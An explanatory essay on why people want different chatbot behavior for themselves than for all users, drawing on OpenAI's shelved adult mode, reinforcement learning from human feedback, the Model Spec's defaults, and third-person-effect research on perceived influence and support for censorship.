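# When people want different AI behavior for themselves than for everyone else

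## Two questions about how an AI system should behave

Hundreds of millions of people use AI chatbots, and the companies that build them have to decide how a chatbot should respond to each kind of request. They can ask people what they want, but the answers can depend on whether people are thinking about their own use of the chatbot or everyone else's.

Suppose an adult asks a chatbot for a short story with explicit sex between two adult characters. We could ask that person two questions: what should the chatbot do for you, and what should it do for everyone? They might well answer that it should write the story for them but generally turn such requests down. Someone else might have no interest in the genre and still think other adults should be able to get it.

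A first-person preference is what a person wants an AI system to do when they are the one using it. A societal judgment is their view of how the system should behave across all users, or of which behavior is best for the world. A self-other asymmetry is a difference between what a person wants, believes or permits for themselves and for other people. It need not involve a contradiction, because one answer is about a single user the person knows very well and the other is about millions of strangers.

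OpenAI has worked through the explicit-fiction case in public. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted ChatGPT to "treat adult users like adults" and to allow erotica for those who had verified their age, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. OpenAI delayed the feature twice, then halted it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors pushed back, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The objections, which Thurrott took from the Financial Times, were that the feature could encourage unhealthy attachments to AI systems and could expose minors to sexual material. Only the first is about the adults who would choose the feature, and neither disputes that some adults want the stories. OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of explicit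 chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

Children complicate the example because almost everyone would treat them differently from adults. Companies can partly separate the two groups. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* describes how the company automatically moves users into a more protective version if its system estimates that they are under 18 or if they give an age between 13 and 17. Age estimates will sometimes be wrong, but the harder disagreement is about adults, so the example covers only adults from here on.

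### How human judgments become model behavior

A language model begins as a program that learns from an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of text. At that stage it can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes the method most developers then use, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses those picks to train a second model, the preference model, which scores any answer, and then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

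In the usual version of the mathematics, the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance. If 60 percent of raters pick A, the gap comes out at about 0.4.

The formula doesn't account for why raters choose one response over another. Suppose 100 raters compare an explicit story with a polite refusal, thinking only of their own use, and 60 choose the story. In a second group of 100, everyone would like the story for themselves, but 40 choose the refusal because they are thinking of the public. Both groups produce the same data and the same gap in scores, even though 60 people in the first group want the story for themselves and all 100 in the second do. The developer couldn't tell from the comparisons which group it had hired.

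Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object to pairwise comparisons partly on this ground. Raters can't indicate whether a choice reflects a personal preference or a view about the public good, or how strongly they hold it. The problem gets worse when developers ask about several things at once. Raters for InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained this way, had to consider whether an answer was helpful, honest and harmless, and the training reduced all of that to one reward signal. Developers can fix some of this by telling raters which question to answer, and OpenAI has since had the same people rank answers both ways. In another method, Constitutional AI, an AI model does much of the comparing based on a short list of written principles, so human judgment enters mostly through whoever writes the list.

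Developers also write down the behavior they are aiming for, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company trains its models to follow the document and tests them against it. The document usually describes the behavior OpenAI is aiming for up to three months ahead. Dozens of employees have contributed text, and public feedback has prompted many of the changes. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the document. Training can lag behind a revision or teach unintended behavior, and it can never cover every situation users bring.

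People's opinions can reach a chatbot through raters' choices or through sentences in a specification. A sentence is more useful here because its writer can state whom it applies to and whether a user may change it.

### Defaults, adjustable settings and fixed limits

A default is what a model does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for anything different. An adjustable setting is any behavior that one of them can change, through a menu or by asking. A fixed limit is a restriction that users cannot switch off.

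OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) makes these distinctions concrete by ranking instructions. No user or business can override the top-ranked rules, most of which prohibit things like contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm or breaking the law. For example, the model must refuse to help build a bomb. Defaults rank lower, and context alone can change some of them. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the default against swearing. Other defaults, such as staying objective, change only when someone explicitly instructs the model to change them, because OpenAI wants any such change to be visible to the user. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, but the ranking remains fundamentally the same, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

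Whether a behavior is adjustable depends on who is trying to adjust it. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can give instructions that outrank their users' instructions. For example, a company that runs a homework helper might forbid romantic fiction, a restriction that the company can lift at any time but a student using the product cannot.

OpenAI's handling of explicit fiction shows that a product can be stricter than its written rules. In early 2025 OpenAI relaxed the Model Spec so that "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited", a line quoted in Wilkins's *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*. That prohibition is a fixed limit. But a company doesn't have to offer every type of content it leaves off the prohibited list, and a product has other layers besides the model, such as monitoring and usage policies. In September 2026 adults who asked ChatGPT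 for erotica were still running into restrictions, and the adult mode had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Without a setting to lift those restrictions, adults face a fixed limit in practice.

A developer has at least four options. The chatbot could refuse to write explicit fiction for anyone, refuse until an adult turns the feature on, write it until an adult turns the feature off, or write it for any adult who asks, with no setting. Whether a person's two answers conflict depends on the design. The person who wanted the story for themselves and a refusal as the general rule can have both if the feature is off by default and adults can turn it on. If the developer allows only one behavior for everybody, that person can have only one of the two.

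An AI model can't avoid having defaults. When a user asks for code and says nothing more, the model must either explain the code or just supply it. OpenAI says it writes defaults down in advance partly so that people can predict what they will get. No default will suit everyone. Joanne Jang, who worked on model behavior at OpenAI, made this point when the company loosened its rules in 2025, The Decoder reported.

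The choice of default matters more when fewer people change it. To change a default, a user has to know that an alternative exists, want it enough to act and find out how to ask for it. Suppose that a chatbot has 500 million users and that one in ten ever changes a particular setting. The other 450 million get whatever the developer picked, including many who would have picked differently if asked. The two questions conflict here because the developer has to give one answer for people it has not heard from.

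Good public figures on how many chatbot users change their settings are hard to find. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 12 percent of people in a large survey asked for some kind of customization when they described how an AI should behave. That figure counts people who brought up the idea, and the share who would ever open a settings menu could be much higher or lower.

### Four questions inside one survey question

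PRISM, the survey behind that figure, also shows how easily people given the same question can end up answering different ones. It recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers from 75 countries. The survey asked them to imagine instructing an AI language model, and to describe in a few sentences the traits it should consistently show and anything they did not want to see. It did not tell them whether to think of themselves or of everybody.

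One person asked for "responses that align with my religious viewpoints", which makes sense for that person's own chatbot but would be a strange rule for everyone's. Others wanted content to be "age-appropriate", evidently with other users in mind. One wanted the AI to guide every human being in a way that would also help society, and another ruled out recommending anything illegal. All of these went into the same pool of answers.

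At least four questions are in play:

- What do I want for myself?
- What do I want other users to get?
- What is best for the world?
- What should the law require?

One person can answer these questions differently without contradicting herself. Suppose a woman enjoys explicit fiction and wants a chatbot to write it for her. She wants other adults to have it too, but only once they have turned it on. She also thinks the world would be slightly better off if no chatbot wrote it, because she expects some couples to drift apart over it and some novelists to lose their income. But she would vote against a ban, because she doesn't trust officials to decide which stories are obscene.

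Her answers about other users and about the world differ because the world includes people who never use a chatbot, such as the novelists and the neglected partners. A survey only about what users should get leaves those people out unless the respondent happens to think of them. The term "societal judgment" covers both the question about other users and the question about the world, so a researcher who wants an answer to only one has to specify which.

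A company's rule binds its customers, who can often go elsewhere, while a law binds every company, carries penalties, and is sometimes enforced wrongly. Someone can therefore think that OpenAI should refuse a request but that no government should force it to. Someone else might be content for companies to sell erotica to adults but still want the law to require age checks.

About 11 percent of the PRISM respondents brought up guardrails, the restrictions that stop a chatbot from producing certain content. Of those, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale counted 65 percent in favor, 23 percent against and 11 percent with mixed feelings. But the survey left open whose chatbot should have guardrails, so the 65 percent could include any mix of people who want them for themselves, for teenagers, or for strangers who might use the answers to hurt someone. Some of the respondents with mixed feelings wanted to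 be able to "tailor how restrictive AI is", which is neither for nor against guardrails.

These responses averaged 40 words, so they record what came to mind first. The sorting was also rough, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Two people who independently coded a sample of the answers reached an agreement score of 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is still clear from the respondents' own words that they mixed the questions. It is also clear that they understood defaults without being taught about them. For example, one person wrote that the AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked".

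### Four places a gap can come from

Even a survey that asked the four questions separately would not explain why a person's answers differ. The table lists four possible reasons people want something different for themselves than for everyone.

| Possible source of the gap | What the person thinks | An example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Others are more vulnerable | The same output would affect other people more than it affects me | "I can read a chatbot's case for a candidate without being swayed. Plenty of voters can't." |
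| Others are less careful | Other people will use the output with less skill or attention than I do | "I check any drug dose a chatbot gives me. Most people will just take it." |
| Others' good should be protected against their choices | Other people would choose something bad for them, and the system should not go along with it | "A companion chatbot should end the conversation at midnight, even if a lonely user wants to go on." |
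| My use costs others | What helps me imposes a cost on people who did not choose it | "I want a chatbot to send out 200 job applications for me. If everyone does that, employers will stop reading them." |

People can give the same answer for several of these reasons. Someone who says explicit fiction is "not for the general public" might believe that lonely readers would grow attached to the chatbot, or that other parents leave their phones unlocked around children. They might be convinced that adults are better off without such stories even when they want them, or be concerned for novelists. The reason matters in practice because it affects what would change the person's mind. Good data on how readers respond could reassure someone worried about attachment, and a reliable age check could satisfy someone worried about unlocked phones. Neither would do much to persuade someone who objects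 to the stories even when the reader is willing and unharmed.

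## Believing that others are more easily influenced and less careful

Two of the four possible sources of the gap are the beliefs that an AI system affects other people more than oneself and that other people use it less carefully. Both are beliefs about facts, so they could be wrong. For example, someone who would let a chatbot argue politics with them, but not with the public, is predicting how the public would respond. Communication researchers have studied the belief about influence for more than forty years, mostly by asking people about news, advertising and pornography. Research on the belief about carelessness is more scattered, but some of it concerns AI directly.

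### Davison's hypothesis

The sociologist W. Phillips Davison started this line of research with *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983). He proposed that most people who encounter a persuasive message in the mass media think it affects others, the "third persons" of the title, more than themselves. He also proposed that some messages lead to action only because somebody expects them to sway others, whether or not they do.

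Researchers now usually distinguish third-person perception from the third-person effect, although many papers use one name for both. Third-person perception is the belief that a message or medium influences other people more than oneself. The third-person effect is the hypothesis that this perception changes attitudes or conduct, such as support for censorship. Each needs its own evidence, since a person can think strangers are gullible and still not want anyone to protect them.

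Davison's own evidence was thin. He described several small experiments and cited old polling, which the blog post *The Third Person Effect* recounts. In 1945 the Opinion Research Corporation ran two surveys asking whether the mass killings of Jews in Europe had changed respondents' attitudes toward Jews in the United States. Nearly four out of five said no in both surveys, but in one, more than half expected other people's attitudes to change, for better or worse.

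These answers don't quite contradict each other. If a fifth of the public did change their minds, then respondents who expected other people to change were right about some of them. But Davison asked whether people overestimate the effects of messages on others or underestimate the effects on themselves, and researchers still struggle with that question. The first error would lead people to ask an AI developer for more restrictions across all users than the facts warrant, while the second would lead them to ask for less protection in their own use than they need.

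### The size of the gap

Most studies since then have asked participants to rate, perhaps from 1 to 7, how much a message influences them and how much it influences other people, and then subtracted one rating from the other. An early meta-analysis of 121 such comparisons from 32 studies found a large average gap (r = .50, where 0 would mean no difference). Students and other convenience samples showed the biggest gaps. Perhaps students think they are smarter than most people, but researchers may also have made the phenomenon look bigger than it is by relying on students.

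Sun, Pan and Shen (2008), in *Understanding the third-person perception*, later pooled 372 comparisons from 106 studies. They found that the gap was robust and did not depend on how researchers had run their studies. It did vary with how vulnerable the others seemed, whether the question described them as similar to the participant, and whether they were a likely audience for the message. It also varied with the message's desirability, meaning whether being influenced by it would be a good thing.

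The table gives the average gap for each kind of message as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the answers. Positive numbers mean people rated the influence on others as greater. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.86 puts the average rating for others above about 80 percent of the ratings people gave themselves. The second column comes from *The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses* (Moser, Paul and colleagues, 2024), which reanalyzed only the comparisons about advertising.

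| Would it be good to be influenced? | All media (Sun and colleagues) | Advertising only (Moser and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Unclear | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Yes | −0.17 | −0.47 |

The negative numbers in the bottom row point to a first-person effect, the reverse belief that a message influences or benefits oneself more than others. Someone who expects strangers to fall for a chatbot's political pitch might also expect to benefit more than most people from a chatbot tutor. Sun and colleagues could not establish that the reversal was real, because their margin of error included zero. Moser and colleagues suspected that some of the questions had confused people. For example, a participant who dislikes rap might report that a song against violence had no influence on them, even though they agree with the lyrics. The question is clearer for advertisements, because they all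 aim to persuade.

The advertising result for desirable messages is based on only seven comparisons. Moser and colleagues therefore turned to a second dataset, on public service announcements such as anti-smoking ads, and found a smaller reversal of −0.16 across 33 comparisons. They had excluded studies they considered unsuitable, and the meta-analysis they were rechecking had reported only −0.09. The first-person effect is probably real, but it is perhaps a fifth as large as the ordinary gap, and the estimate depends somewhat on which studies are included.

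For the example of explicit fiction, the closest evidence is a survey of 722 people reported in *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others*. Respondents rated how much pornography, beer commercials and graphic violence offended and harmed themselves and others. The gap between ratings for self and others was almost the same for all three on harm, between 0.62 and 0.69, but on offense it ranged from 0.09 for beer commercials to 0.43 for pornography. People seem to hold a general belief that media harm others more, and to adjust it little for the content. If so, a respondent who says that explicit stories would harm other users might say much the same about beer commercials.

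The gap also grows when the others are more socially distant from the participant, and when the question is about people in the whole country rather than the participant's hometown, according to the literature review in *Comparing quantum versus Markov random walk models of judgements measured by rating scales*. In a survey question about how an AI system should behave for everyone, the others are about as distant from the participant as a group can be.

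### Why people see a gap

An experiment by Müller and Scherr, in *Reducing the Bias*, shows which rating changes, the one people give themselves or the one they give others. They analyzed responses from 431 members of a German online panel. Everyone read an invented interview about using a tanning bed before sunbathing. In one version, a cancer researcher warned that this raised the risk of skin cancer. In the other, a representative of the tanning lobby argued that it prevented skin cancer, and the interviewer occasionally challenged him. Both versions included a box of facts about the cancer risk. Participants then rated how much the arguments influenced their own judgments and those of the general population.

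Participants who received no further instructions rated how much they would be influenced at an average of 4.68 out of 7 for the cancer researcher and 1.65 for the lobbyist. For the general population, their average ratings were 3.83 and 4.09, a difference small enough to be chance. The gap between self and public therefore reversed mainly because the self-ratings changed, as if participants thought the public would be moderately influenced by anybody.

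One explanation is self-enhancement. People describe themselves in whatever way looks better, so they admit to learning from a doctor but deny listening to a lobbyist. On this account, third-person perception is a case of the better-than-average effect, the tendency to rate one's own abilities and traits above the average peer's. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) pooled 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants and found the tendency to be large and consistent. In one survey of a million students taking the SAT, a college admission test, 85 percent rated themselves above average at getting along with others. The effect is stronger in people with higher self-esteem, and weaker in East Asian samples than among Americans of European descent.

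Self-enhancement extends beyond opinions about media to prejudice, which, like gullibility, few people want to admit. *A Meta‐Analysis of Self–Other Differences in Prejudice*, by Narciso, Mendonça and Mata, found that people attribute more prejudice to others than to themselves. The average gap was 0.71, though it varied greatly between studies.

Another explanation is that people know more about themselves than about others. *Behind the third-person effect*, by McLeod, Detenber and Eveland, found that people judge effects on others by a crude rule, that more exposure means more influence, but consider more conditions when judging themselves. A person knows that she had already decided how to vote before a chatbot tried to persuade her, or that she looked up one of its claims and found it was wrong. She may know only that there are a lot of other users and that they talk to chatbots every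 day.

The tanning experiment can't separate these explanations. Being influenced by the doctor's interview would look good, but that interview was also far more credible, so participants could have been reporting accurately that the doctor had persuaded them and the lobbyist hadn't. Even then, they overestimated the lobbyist's influence on the public. If a box of facts protected almost everyone in the study from the lobbyist, it would probably protect many other readers too.

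Another result slightly supports self-enhancement. Müller and Scherr asked some participants to read the interview from the perspective of other readers. Those participants rated the lobbyist's influence on themselves at 2.34, compared with 1.65 for participants who just read it, while their ratings for the public stayed about the same. If people could directly observe how much an argument had influenced them, imagining other readers shouldn't have changed their ratings of themselves much. But perhaps imagining other readers made the arguments more persuasive.

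The gap could also come from asking the two questions together. A participant who has just given herself a 3 may feel that she should give others a different number. To test this, a researcher would need three groups: people who rate only themselves, people who rate only others, and people who do both. If asking both questions produces the gap, the gap should be smaller or absent between the two groups that answer only one.

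The studies of AI tools in *People have different expectations for their own versus others' use* (Purcell, Dong and colleagues, 2024) come close to this design. British participants rated how likely they and others were to use such tools. In a later study, American participants answered only about themselves or only about others. The gap between self and others was 23 percent of the scale's length in the British study and 31 percent in the American one. The countries and scales differed, and the questions were about use rather than influence, but the gap clearly appears even when each person answers only one question.

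Question wording is harder to dismiss as a cause. In *The Third-Person Effect 40 Years After Davison Penned It* (2023), a review of the field, Richard Perloff and Lijiang Shen point out that asking about "effects" discourages people from admitting to any. Someone who denies that a chatbot affected him might still agree that it got him thinking differently about a tax proposal, so researchers could ask about that instead.

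The journal that published the review also invited other researchers to reply, and in the resulting collection, *Another Point of View* (Schmierbach, Andsager and colleagues, 2023), almost nobody doubts that people report a gap between a message's influence on themselves and on others. The sharpest doubts are about whether the gap makes anyone support restrictions, but some researchers also question what it measures. Mike Schmierbach, the journal's editor, objects that subtracting one rating from the other hides where the difference comes from. One person might rate a message's influence as 1 (almost none) on herself and 4 on others, while another rates it as 4 on herself and 7 (the maximum) on others. Both have a gap of 3, but the first might see little reason to worry about a persuasive chatbot, while the second might want protection from it herself.

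Schmierbach also suggests that memory contributes. News reports often describe people whom media have supposedly led astray, and readers tend to blame those people's weak character. When readers' own behavior changes after watching or reading something, they can usually think of another reason. People who have read about somebody's obsession with a companion chatbot have a vivid example of what other users are like, and they are less likely to have heard about users who got bored after a week.

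Ignorance about others may widen the gap, and Myojung Chung describes evidence that information about them can narrow it. When readers could see a range of comments from ordinary people under a news article, they inferred that the article hadn't swayed everybody, and the gap shrank. But partisan comments under a balanced news story widened it. Chatbot users can't see how others respond, because other people's conversations are private.

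None of these explanations covers all the findings. Self-enhancement best explains why the pattern reverses for desirable messages, and ignorance best explains the role of distance and visible reactions. The difference matters to a developer who surveys the public, because better information about how chatbots affect people could correct a mistake that comes from ignorance but may do less for someone who enjoys feeling harder to fool than everyone else.

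### When the belief is a mistake

Suppose ten people use the same chatbot. If each one rates its influence on themselves at 3 out of 7 and its average influence on the other nine at 6, they can't all be right.

To see why, let x₁ to x₁₀ be the true influence on each person, and let S be the total. The correct answer to the question about others, for person i, is (S − xᵢ)/9. Adding up the ten correct answers gives

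(10S − S)/9 = S

so they average S/10. The ten correct answers about oneself also add up to S and average S/10. If everybody answered correctly, the two averages would be equal. In this group they are 3 and 6, so somebody has made a mistake.

Any one member may still be right. If a member is right about both themselves and the others, their influence score is 3 and the other nine average 6, so the group's total is 57. With that total, three members could be right if the other seven averaged just under 7, but four could not, because the remaining six would have to average 7.5 on a scale that stops at 7. So at least seven of the ten are wrong about themselves, the others, or both.

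The result changes if the measure has no ceiling. Suppose the ten people estimate how many hours a week they lose to a companion chatbot, and they again answer 3 for themselves and 6 for the others. If nine of them lose 3 hours and the tenth loses 30, all nine are right about both themselves and the others, because the average for the others is (8 × 3 + 30)/9 = 6. Only the tenth person is wrong, and underestimates their own loss by 27 hours.

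Some of the harms people worry about from AI could be concentrated in a small number of users. If so, most people would be correct to say that a chatbot affects them less than it affects the average user. But the average would describe almost nobody well, and a developer would learn more by asking what share of users are seriously harmed.

Comparing people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of others reveals a bias only if the raters are also the people being rated. If a class of philosophy students all say they are harder to persuade than the general public, they could all be right. Some studies of third-person perception have this weakness because they ask students about people in general. Participants also have to use the scale the same way for both questions. Someone who counts only a changed vote as influence on herself, but counts a moment's doubt as influence on a stranger,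 will report a gap even if both reacted the same way.

Even a clear failure of the test doesn't answer Davison's question. If the true average in the group of ten is 3, everyone has overestimated the influence on others. If it is 6, at least eight of the ten have underestimated the influence on themselves. The average could also lie in between, so a researcher has to measure actual influence to find out.

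A study by Sungeun Chung and colleagues, which Patrick Meirick describes in his reply to the review, compared how far election polls moved people's opinions of candidates with how far people thought their opinions had moved. It combined an experiment with a survey that questioned the same people twice. Participants made both of Davison's errors: they underestimated the polls' effect on themselves and overestimated it on others. Those who had moved toward the leading candidate thought that others had moved further in that direction, when others had moved less. Those who had moved away from the leader likewise thought that others had moved further away, when others had moved less.

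Participants seem to have assumed that everyone else shared their own reaction, and then exaggerated it. If that happens with chatbots, a person who liked a candidate more after a conversation would expect others to like the candidate even more, and a person who was put off would expect others to be put off too. Researchers could test this by recording people's opinions before and after a political conversation with a chatbot and asking them to estimate how much their own opinions and other users' opinions changed.

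Meirick also gives a reason to doubt people who feel immune to media influence. He found in several analyses of survey data that people who consumed more Fox News and other conservative media held more conservative opinions, and that this association tended to be stronger among Democrats than Republicans. These surveys can't prove that the programs changed anyone's mind, but he suggests that partisans may underestimate how much the other side's media would soften their views. If so, people who feel safest using a chatbot that leans toward the other side could be among those it influences most.

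But some of this confidence is justified. Benjamin Lyons and Ye Sun warn that the standard questions measure real differences between people as well as bias. Someone who follows politics closely may be harder to mislead about politics. A pharmacist who says she would catch a chatbot's mistake about a drug dose, while most people wouldn't, is probably right. A developer who dismisses every such statement as vanity would lose useful information about who needs protection.

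### Beliefs about how other people use AI

People also tend to think they handle things more carefully than others do, and driving is the standard example. In a classic study that Zell and colleagues describe, American and Swedish students ranked their driving safety and skill against other students at their own university, and on average they placed themselves well above the middle. Half of any group must fall below the median, so some of the students must have overrated themselves.

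Purcell and colleagues asked people about AI tools that change how users come across to others, such as by improving the style or content of their emails or changing their appearance or facial expressions during video calls. In the first study, in August 2021, a representative sample of 477 people in the UK rated others' likelihood of using such tools at 3.73 on a scale from 1 to 5, and their own at 2.80. In the second, a year later, a representative sample of 765 people in the US used a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 71 among those asked about others and 40 among those asked about themselves.

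The second study nearly meets the conditions for the test of error. Participants were randomly assigned to a question, and both groups represented the same population, so accurate forecasts should have produced similar averages. However, "How likely are others to use such technology?" could mean how likely the typical person is to use it, or how likely it is that some people will. On the second reading, someone who was certain that a few colleagues would alter their faces on video calls could sensibly answer 100.

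If the gap reflects an error, the study can't show which group made it, because Purcell and colleagues had no data on actual use. Their 2023 preprint, *Fears about AI-mediated communication*, stated that people "overestimate" others' use. The summary of the journal version makes the safer claim that people expect others to use the tools more than they would themselves. The forecasts about oneself could easily have been less accurate. Participants rated their familiarity with the tools at only 27 out of 100 on average, and three months after the second study OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had a million users within five days.

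The American participants also rated how acceptable it would be to use each tool. Each additional 10 points of acceptability went with 7.8 more points of expected use among people asked about themselves, but only 3.4 more among people asked about others. In the preprint, Purcell and colleagues concluded that people expect others to use AI irresponsibly. In the journal version, they wrote more cautiously that people may not expect others to follow the same principles.

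A person who finds face-altering software unacceptable has good reason to predict that she won't use it, but much less reason to predict that strangers won't, because they may not share her opinion. The weaker relationship between people's own views and their predictions about others could therefore simply reflect an understanding that values differ. It needn't mean that they think others are careless. Asking whether others would do things that those others considered wrong would be a better measure of distrust.

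The same participants were slightly stricter about their own use, rating its acceptability at 53 out of 100, compared with 58 for use by others. The difference is small, and one chart caption in the paper describes the ratings as no different, but it runs against the idea that people always excuse themselves.

*Acceptability lies in the eye of the beholder* (Celiktutan, Klesse and Tuk, 2024) found across nine studies with 4,498 participants that people judged their own use of ChatGPT to be more acceptable than other people's, and gave themselves more credit for the result than they gave others. The tasks included job applications, student assignments and brainstorming. According to a Rotterdam School of Management press release, *New Research Reveals How Blind We Are to the Influence of AI*, people attributed 54 percent of the work to themselves when they judged their own output, but 38 percent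 to the person when they judged someone else's.

Celiktutan and colleagues attribute this to people's different assumptions about how they and others got the work done. People think that they mostly use ChatGPT for inspiration, while others have it do the work for them. As with the beliefs about influence, people give a fuller and kinder account of their own behavior, which they know from the inside. An applicant remembers rewriting the second paragraph of their own cover letter but sees only the finished page of someone else's.

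Some of the 16-point difference in credit could reflect a real difference in how much of the work people did themselves. According to the press release, participants who did the tasks could choose whether to use ChatGPT, while the others judged someone who had used it. If some of the first group barely used it, they were right to claim more credit. A fairer comparison would have both groups judge the same documents, with a record of which parts ChatGPT wrote.

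The two sets of studies may disagree about acceptability because they put people in different positions. Most of Purcell and colleagues' participants were imagining tools they hardly knew that would change their words, voice or face in front of somebody else. People who thought using such tools reveals something about a person's character expected to use them less, and this relationship was stronger when they were thinking about themselves. They may have been protecting their reputations. In Celiktutan and colleagues' studies, people judged work they had done or remembered doing with ChatGPT, so they had something to justify and an explanation of how they had done it. People may start out strict about an unfamiliar tool and become more lenient once they depend on it, but establishing this would take a study that followed the same people over time.

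The difference between inspiration and outsourcing affects how a developer should read an answer. Suppose someone says that a chatbot should help her with essays but should not write essays for students in general. She may think she is describing an acceptable use and an unacceptable one when she and the students type nearly identical requests. Showing her a sample of real requests, including her own, would reveal whether she still wanted to treat them differently.

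People also seem less suspicious of an individual than of others in general, and can apparently believe that everyone is using AI while still taking a particular email at face value. PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* describes experiments in which people generally did not suspect that AI had helped write the messages they read. Those who often sent AI-written messages themselves were no more suspicious than anyone else, which surprised the researchers.

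## From beliefs about others to support for restrictions

Most researchers have tested the third-person effect, the second half of Davison's hypothesis, by asking whether people are more likely to support censoring a message when they see a larger gap between its influence on others and on themselves. The messages have usually been pornography, violence or advertising. Some recent surveys cover social media and ChatGPT instead, and not all of their results fit the older pattern.

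### Larger gaps usually go with more support

*Thinking about the media* (McLeod, Wise and Perryman, 2017) lists studies that linked the gap to support for censoring pornography, sex and violence on television, gambling advertisements, violent video games, and rap and death metal. A 2008 meta-analysis by Xu and Gonzenbach also found that people with larger gaps were more inclined to act against the content, according to Zhang's summary in *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others* (2023).

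A study in Singapore, however, found no link between the gap and support for censoring films with gay characters. Another study found that people who thought Facebook had negative effects were no keener than others to see it regulated. McLeod, Wise and Perryman conclude that research on the gap's consequences is less consistent than research on the gap itself.

Sun, Shen and Pan (2008), in *On the behavioral component of the third-person effect*, argued that people want to restrict messages with a bad influence, correct messages with an ambiguous one and amplify messages with a good one. Someone who expects a chatbot's case for a candidate to sway other voters might therefore want it to refuse to make it, but might also be satisfied if it gave the other candidate's case too, which a survey that offers only a ban will not show.

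People also act on beliefs about others to protect themselves. Before January 2000, when some forecasters predicted that computers would fail at the change of date, one group of researchers found that people were inclined to stock up on food, water and gasoline because they expected news coverage to make everyone else panic and cause shortages.

### What subtraction hides

McLeod, Wise and Perryman describe an analysis of 73 studies, more than three-quarters of which measured the gap by subtracting one rating from the other. Schmierbach objects that subtraction makes ratings of 1 and 4 look the same as ratings of 4 and 7. This problem becomes more serious when researchers use the gap to predict something else, because a person who gives the higher pair of ratings expects far more harm and might want a ban for that reason alone.

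Let S be the perceived effect on oneself and O the perceived effect on others. Researchers typically use regression, a method that estimates how much an outcome changes with each predictor when the others stay the same. If the gap is the only predictor, the model is

support = a + b(O − S) = a + bO − bS

This forces the two ratings to have equal and opposite effects. Suppose Maria and Tom both rate the harm that explicit stories do to others at 6 out of 7, but Maria rates the harm to herself at 1 and Tom rates the harm to himself at 5. If b is positive, the model predicts that Maria will support a ban more strongly than Tom. That could be true if, for example, Tom likes the stories or Maria feels qualified to decide for weaker people. But Tom has a reason to support a ban that Maria lacks, since it would protect him too.

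An analysis that includes only the gap can't show which prediction is right. Because O is part of the gap, the gap will tend to correlate with support even if people ignore the effect on themselves.

Several researchers have tried to solve this with the "diamond" model, which uses both the gap (O − S) and the sum (O + S) as predictors. The sum is meant to capture how powerful a person thinks the content is overall, leaving the gap to capture the comparison between self and others. But the model contains the same information as one that uses O and S separately. If c is the effect of O and d is the effect of S, then

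cO + dS = ((c − d)/2)(O − S) + ((c + d)/2)(O + S)

Suppose each extra point of perceived harm to others raises support for censorship by 0.4, and perceived harm to oneself has no effect. The diamond model will then estimate an effect of 0.2 for the gap between the two. A researcher might take this as evidence that people support censorship because they see themselves as less vulnerable than others, even though only perceived harm to others affects support in this example.

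Chung and Moon (2016), in *Is the Third-Person Effect Real?*, estimated average effects from the reports of 13 studies with 6,414 participants in total, then reanalyzed the individual answers of 692 people in another study. In both analyses, the perceived effect on others predicted attitudes to censorship better than the gap between perceived effects on others and on oneself. McLeod, Wise and Perryman describe a study of political attack ads in which support for restricting the ads was associated with their perceived effect on others but not with the gap.

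A developer can therefore better predict whether someone will back a restriction by asking how much harm they expect it to prevent than by asking whether they consider themselves an exception. If they have overestimated the harm to others, better information could change their mind. Convincing them that they are as gullible as everyone else could make them more careful, but it might do little to change their views on censorship.

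Some evidence still favors the comparison between oneself and others. Altay and Acerbi (2023) ran two surveys of about 300 people each in the UK and repeated them in the US. The belief that others are more vulnerable to misinformation than oneself was the strongest and most reliable predictor of how dangerous people thought misinformation was. However, people can think misinformation is dangerous without wanting to restrict it, and those who think others are vulnerable will naturally see more danger.

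*When it affects me* (2026) shows how easily the statistics can mislead. It reports a survey of 400 South Korean social media users in August 2020, when concern about COVID-19 was rising quickly there. On scales from 1 to 5, respondents rated the influence of COVID-19 misinformation at 3.48 on others and 2.31 on themselves, and their support for regulating it averaged 4.21. The paper's main conclusion is that perceived influence on others predicts support for regulation only when people also feel influenced themselves.

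In the fitted model, each additional point of perceived influence on others changes support by

−0.09 + 0.17 × S

The claim that influence on others "alone" has no effect rests on the −0.09, which applies to someone whose perceived influence on themselves (S) is 0, an answer nobody could give because the scale started at 1. At the average S of 2.31, each extra point of perceived influence on others went with 0.30 more support for regulation, and the margin of error excluded zero. The relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance only among people who felt unusually little influence on themselves, around 1.3. Typical respondents, who thought misinformation had only a modest influence on them, still wanted more regulation if they thought it influenced others a lot.

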